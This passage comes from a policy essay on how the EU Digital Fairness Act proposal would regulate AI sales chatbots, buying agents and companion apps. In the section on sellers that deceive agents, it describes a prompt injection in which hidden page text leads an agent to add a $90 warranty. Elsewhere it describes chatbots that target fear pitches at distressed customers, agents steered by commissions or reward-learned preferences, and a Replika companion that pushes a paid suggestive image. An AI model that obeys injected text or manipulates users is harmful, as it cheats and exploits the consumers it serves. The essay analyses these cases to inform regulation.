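Honest sellers have reason to worry about the word "manipulate". Dickinson objects to Article 25 because such language can cover offers that are merely persuasive, and this objection would apply to far more businesses under Article 10. The Commission would reduce the uncertainty more by giving examples of lawful emotional appeals than by listing more banned ones.

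### Profiling for advertisements and prices

Article 12 would restrict advertising based on *profiling*, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics from personal data. A trader could not target such advertisements at people it knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, or base them on especially sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions.

The warranty chatbot probably profiles its customers, because EU data protection law counts an automated evaluation of someone's economic situation as profiling. But the law does not list money worries as especially sensitive data, so the protection could be arbitrary. Article 12 does not protect a customer who writes only that he is short of money, but it may apply to the same pitch if he adds that an illness has kept him from working, because the system is then using health data.

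According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain this ban. The ban would have addressed pitch C most directly, but it would also have been the hardest rule for an honest seller to follow, because the seller would need to know which facts about a customer count as vulnerabilities and when an offer exploits them. A narrower rule could name particular uses of data, such as choosing a sales message because the customer appears to be in financial difficulty.

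Article 13, on personalised prices, has a similar gap. Suppose the chatbot charged worried customers $110 for the warranty and everyone else $90. The extra $20 would be easy to measure, and the shop could breach the article if it knew these customers were vulnerable. Pitch C keeps the price at $90 and changes only the argument, so Article 13 does not apply, even though the pitch may lead a customer to spend $90 he would otherwise have kept.

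Some of the proposal's other limits protect only minors (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*), so an adult in distress would have to rely on the general rules.

### Agents that buy for their users

Busch cites a survey in which 46% of EU consumers said they used AI tools to discover products and 63% to compare offers. According to one forecast, AI agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. CERRE published Busch's paper in July 2026, before the proposal appeared, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

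The paper warns that an agent's provider may have its own interests. If it sells products, or takes money from companies that do, it has a reason to steer purchases towards those products. A user can look through a page of search results, but she cannot see how an agent reached its choice. Busch suggests giving providers a duty of "loyalty by design" and requiring them to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent.

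Article 26 of the proposal resembles this idea. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the law firm William Fry, explains that the article covers traders who offer consumers software that can take decisions with legal effects, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three levels of autonomy, which she could change at any time:

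- she confirms every contract
- she confirms only contracts that meet criteria she has set, such as those above a certain price
- the agent buys without asking her

Whenever a consumer has to confirm a contract, the agent must first show her the key information about it. Even at the third level, she keeps her ordinary consumer rights. Article 26 does not cover financial services, and Article 27 relaxes some information duties when software acts on both sides of a sale.

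Under Article 26(4)(b), if the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has any conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer for confirmation, however much freedom she has given it to act without consulting her. Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a washing machine for under $600 without consulting her, and one manufacturer pays the provider $30 per sale. The agent can order a rival's machine immediately, but if it selects that manufacturer's machine, it must tell her about the payment and wait for her to confirm.

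William Fry describes this rule as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. Unlike a "Sponsored" label, the rule gives providers a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest, because an agent funded by subscriptions can offer full autonomy, while one funded by commissions has to keep interrupting its users for confirmation. People who cannot afford a subscription would bear most of this inconvenience. Someone whose free agent makes 40 purchases a year, 30 of them from merchants that pay the provider, would receive 30 requests for confirmation.

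A user who gets frequent confirmation requests might soon approve them without reading. Stroebele Romero fears that one of the proposal's rules could likewise become the new cookie banner. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, similarly criticises the proposal for leaving too much of the work to users. Disclosure would probably still help a minority of users, as it did when Salvi and colleagues told book buyers which titles the shop had promoted.

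The rule also has gaps. It covers payments and conflicts of interest, but an agent can acquire a preference that nobody paid for. If a developer rewards an agent for completed orders, the agent may learn to favour shops whose checkout rarely fails, even when they charge more. The provider might then have no conflict of interest to disclose. Article 26 also does not cover an assistant that recommends a washing machine but leaves the purchase to its user. The present rules on hidden advertising would still have to cover that assistant.

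Busch would consider stronger protection where no person reviews a purchase, including mandatory "circuit-breakers" that require a person's new approval above a certain value or for certain products. Under Article 26, the consumer sets any price limit herself. A person who gave her agent full autonomy on the first day could therefore discover months later that it has booked a $3,000 holiday. EU buyers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but not from a hotel booking for fixed dates.

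Busch also asks who should pay when an agent buys the wrong product, exceeds its spending limit or obeys a criminal's instructions. Busch finds little specific guidance in EU consumer law on how to divide that loss among the consumer, the provider and the seller. The proposal does clarify whether an agent can accept an obligation to pay on someone's behalf, another of Busch's concerns, since the third level of autonomy would make little sense if agents could not.

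An American court has reached a comparable view of who is acting. In August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had obtained against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. Legal 500 reports that the judges decided on the available evidence that, under federal computer-crime law, a shopper who instructs such an agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems.

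### Sellers that deceive the agent

Software may be immune to some sales tricks. A countdown clock or an appeal to guilt should have less effect on an agent than on a tired person. Busch calls this benefit plausible but unproven, because research has not settled how far language models share human biases. Other tricks work only on software. A seller can change how an agent classifies a product by altering its photograph in a way no person would notice, or can hide an instruction in a web page, which security researchers call *prompt injection*.

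Suppose a shop's page contains invisible text for AI agents stating that the extended warranty is compulsory. An agent adds the warranty, and its user pays $90 more. Article 26 regulates the agent's provider, and Article 10 protects "consumers" from deceptive interfaces. The shop might argue that it deceived no consumer, because only a program read the text. A court could reasonably reject this argument, since a seller who lies to a buyer's human representative also cheats the buyer. However, the "average consumer" in the law is still an imagined person, not a program.

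Busch lists the lack of any rule protecting agents from manipulation among the most urgent gaps in EU law. Lawmakers could close much of this gap with a one-sentence general rule that a practice aimed at a consumer's agent counts as a practice aimed at the consumer. The rule would not depend on any particular technology and would cost honest sellers almost nothing.

Busch also proposes "compliance by protocol". Agents and shops communicate through shared technical standards, which could require a shop to send the price, the delivery terms and the right of withdrawal before an order can go through. Busch would wait to write such detailed rules until it is clear which standards businesses will use, but advises acting early on the basic questions, because business practices and market structures are hard to change once companies depend on them. Dickinson draws the opposite lesson from uncertainty.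 The two disagree less about a short general rule than about detailed technical ones.

### Advertising inside companion chats

A companion app raises a different problem from a shopping agent because its user has not come to buy anything. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, argues that the law should keep commercial and non-commercial conversation apart. If a user says she feels ugly and the companion sympathizes, then recommends a face cream in the same tone, she may take the recommendation as part of the sympathy. In Figueroa's view, the harm goes beyond one undisclosed payment, because the user can no longer tell care from selling.

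Companion apps had not fully adopted such advertising when Figueroa wrote, though OpenAI had begun to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Some apps had already used their relationships with users to sell their own services. Figueroa describes an experiment in which the researcher Claire Boine set the companion app Replika to friendship mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, the companion wrote that it missed her and offered her a picture of itself. The app then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive image and asked her to buy a subscription to see it clearly.

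Figueroa thinks the best existing basis for a ban is Article 7 of the UCPD, which treats a hidden commercial purpose as a misleading omission. Article 7 fits well when the companion conceals a payment, but less well in Boine's case, since a request to subscribe is obviously commercial. Figueroa also cites the American Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act as a precedent for regulating the point where one dealing leads into another. The Act restricts sellers that approach a customer just after she has bought from someone else, through a page that looks like part of the same purchase.

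He considers the AI Act less suitable, partly because he reads its bans as depending on bad intent and fixed categories of vulnerability. The first point is doubtful because the Commission's guidelines cover unintended manipulation. The second is better supported, since those guidelines exclude loneliness from the listed vulnerabilities. The Act also requires significant harm, which is hard to show when each unwanted purchase is small and the losses accumulate slowly.

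The Digital Fairness Act's rules on influencers could offer a model. Article 11 would require influencers to label every commercial message "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Article 3(15) defines influencer marketing by a trader's popularity with an audience, so these duties would not normally cover an AI companion that talks to one person. But that person may trust the companion at least as much as a follower trusts an influencer.

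The mildest reform would be a label on every message, but the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment suggest that its effect might be small. Figueroa's proposed amendment would go further by keeping advertising out of the dialogue and out of the companion's own voice. An app could still show a separate advertisement beside the chat, which would limit the revenue that free services lose. To stop what happened to Boine, the rule would have to cover the operator's own subscriptions as well as other companies' products. It should also let a companion answer when a user asks about a product or a price, since the user has started the commercial conversation.

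### Rules for how companies train and test sales systems

The Digital Fairness Act mostly regulates what reaches the consumer. Lawmakers could also regulate the process that produces it, with rules on the information a system uses, the goal it is trained on, the tests its developer must run, and the records its developer must keep.

A law could ban the use of inferred distress or financial hardship to choose a sales message. Such a rule is practical, because Javo already worked without inferring hardship. It would stop the warranty chatbot from targeting worried customers with pitch C, but it might not protect them. If the shop also had to drop pitch B, the chatbot would send pitch C to everyone, and the same 240 worried customers would still buy the warranty.

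The ban should cover using a customer's distress to sell, but still allow a system to use it to stop selling or to direct the person to help. A salesperson who learns that a customer cannot pay his rent can rightly advise him to skip the warranty, and a chatbot should be able to do the same. Regulators would also have to check whether systems have found other signals that serve the same purpose. A system that no longer uses remarks about money might learn that short messages late at night predict the same response.

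**Limits on training objectives.** The strictest rule would forbid developers to reward a system for sales at all. This seems too broad. It would have prohibited Javo, which learned from customers' progress towards a sale and made fewer unsupported claims than the general-purpose model it competed with. A better rule might require the reward to include something that matters to the buyer. For example, the system could receive credit only when a buyer later shows that he understood the purchase:

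> π(x) = argmaxₘ E[ R × U | m, x ]

Here *R* is 1 for a sale, and *U* is 1 if the buyer passes the test of understanding and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80% of buyers pass after plain facts. Among ordinary customers, plain facts would then earn credit in 3.2% of chats. Pitch B, which sells to 5%, would lose its advantage if fewer than 64% of its buyers passed. Among worried customers, pitch C sells to 12% and would lose its advantage only if fewer than about 27% of its buyers passed. Far more of them would probably pass, since pitch C contains no false statement.

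This objective would therefore discourage the false pitch but not the frightening one. A reward that also counted cancellations or later regret would better capture the problem with pitch C, but the results would take longer to arrive, and some people regret fair purchases.

The training objective is easier to regulate for buying agents. A law could forbid providers from rewarding an agent for the commission it earns. Article 26(4)(b) requires the user's approval for a purchase that involves a conflict of interest, whereas this rule would stop the provider from training the agent to favor such purchases.

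The rules could require a developer to test its system on people who are likely to be susceptible, such as volunteers with debts, before offering it to the public. A few hundred volunteers would be enough to detect an effect as large as that of pitch C. The researchers could use imaginary purchases or refund any real ones, so nobody would lose money. Simulated customers would be cheaper but may respond differently from real ones. A test also becomes outdated if the system keeps learning from customers, so the developer would have to repeat it after each major update.

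The shop could keep a permanent comparison group by giving only plain facts to a random 5% of customers. In a year, the group would include about 100 people with money worries. Comparing them with the other 1,900 customers who have money worries would have roughly a four-in-five chance of revealing the effect of pitch C. The shop would lose about 12 sales out of 640, or $1,080, including 8 that would have come from the fear pitch.

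A law could require companies to keep each version of a recurring sales message, along with the dates it was used, the kinds of customer who received it, the resulting sales and the settings that determined what the system was rewarded for. Without these records, an investigator cannot reconstruct what a system tried and why it settled on one pitch. The requirement would also remove the advantage that a company now gains by discarding evidence or never collecting it. The main risk is to privacy, because chats can reveal customers' debts and illnesses. Companies could reduce this risk by deleting names, recording only broad categories of customer, and keeping full conversations only for a small random sample.

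Dickinson is right that large companies can absorb fixed costs like these more easily than small sellers can. The duties to test and keep records should therefore fall mainly on the developer, which can test one model for many shops. A shop that writes a fixed script for its chatbot and trains no model should be exempt, since it already knows every sentence its customers will read.

### Which rule would catch which practice

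Addressing pitch B requires better evidence and enforcement more than a new ban. For pitch C, the most useful addition would be a narrow ban on using signs of hardship or distress to choose a sales message, backed by records that reveal when sellers use substitutes for those signs. Sellers could still give the same warning to all customers. Paid recommendations should be clearly disclosed when a person is buying and covered by the agent rule in Article 26 when software is buying.

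| Rule | Pitch B: unsupported claim | Pitch C: targeted fear | Paid agent recommendation | Cost to honest sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing EU bans on misleading practices | Yes | Only if it omits something important | Probably, if the payment is hidden | Low; they need evidence for factual claims |
| DFA Article 5(3): vulnerability by circumstance | Adds little | Possibly, for customers in serious difficulty | Adds little | Low to moderate; the threshold is uncertain |
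| DFA Article 10: manipulative interfaces | Probably, if a conversation counts | Possibly, if a conversation counts | Possibly, if the design hides the payment | Moderate; "manipulate" is vague |
| DFA Article 12: limits on profiling | No | Only for known minors or especially sensitive data | Only in the same cases | Low |
| DFA Article 26: buying agents | No | No | Yes, if the agent can conclude the contract | Low for agents without conflicts; repeated confirmations for others |
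| General ban on advertising that exploits vulnerability (not in Article 12) | Only if targeted at a vulnerability | Yes | Only if it exploits a vulnerability | High, unless the law names the forbidden uses |
| Test of customers' understanding | Yes, if the test covers the claim | Probably not | Possibly, if the test covers the payment | Moderate; they must survey buyers |
| Ban on using distress or hardship to sell | No | Stops the targeting but not the pitch | No, unless it uses such data | Low, if they may still use the data to help |
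| Limits on training objectives | Possibly | Only if the reward counts regret or cancellations | Yes, if commissions cannot enter the reward | Moderate; training takes longer |
| Tests on susceptible groups and records of variants | Provide evidence | Provide evidence | Provide evidence | Moderate for developers; low for shops with fixed scripts |
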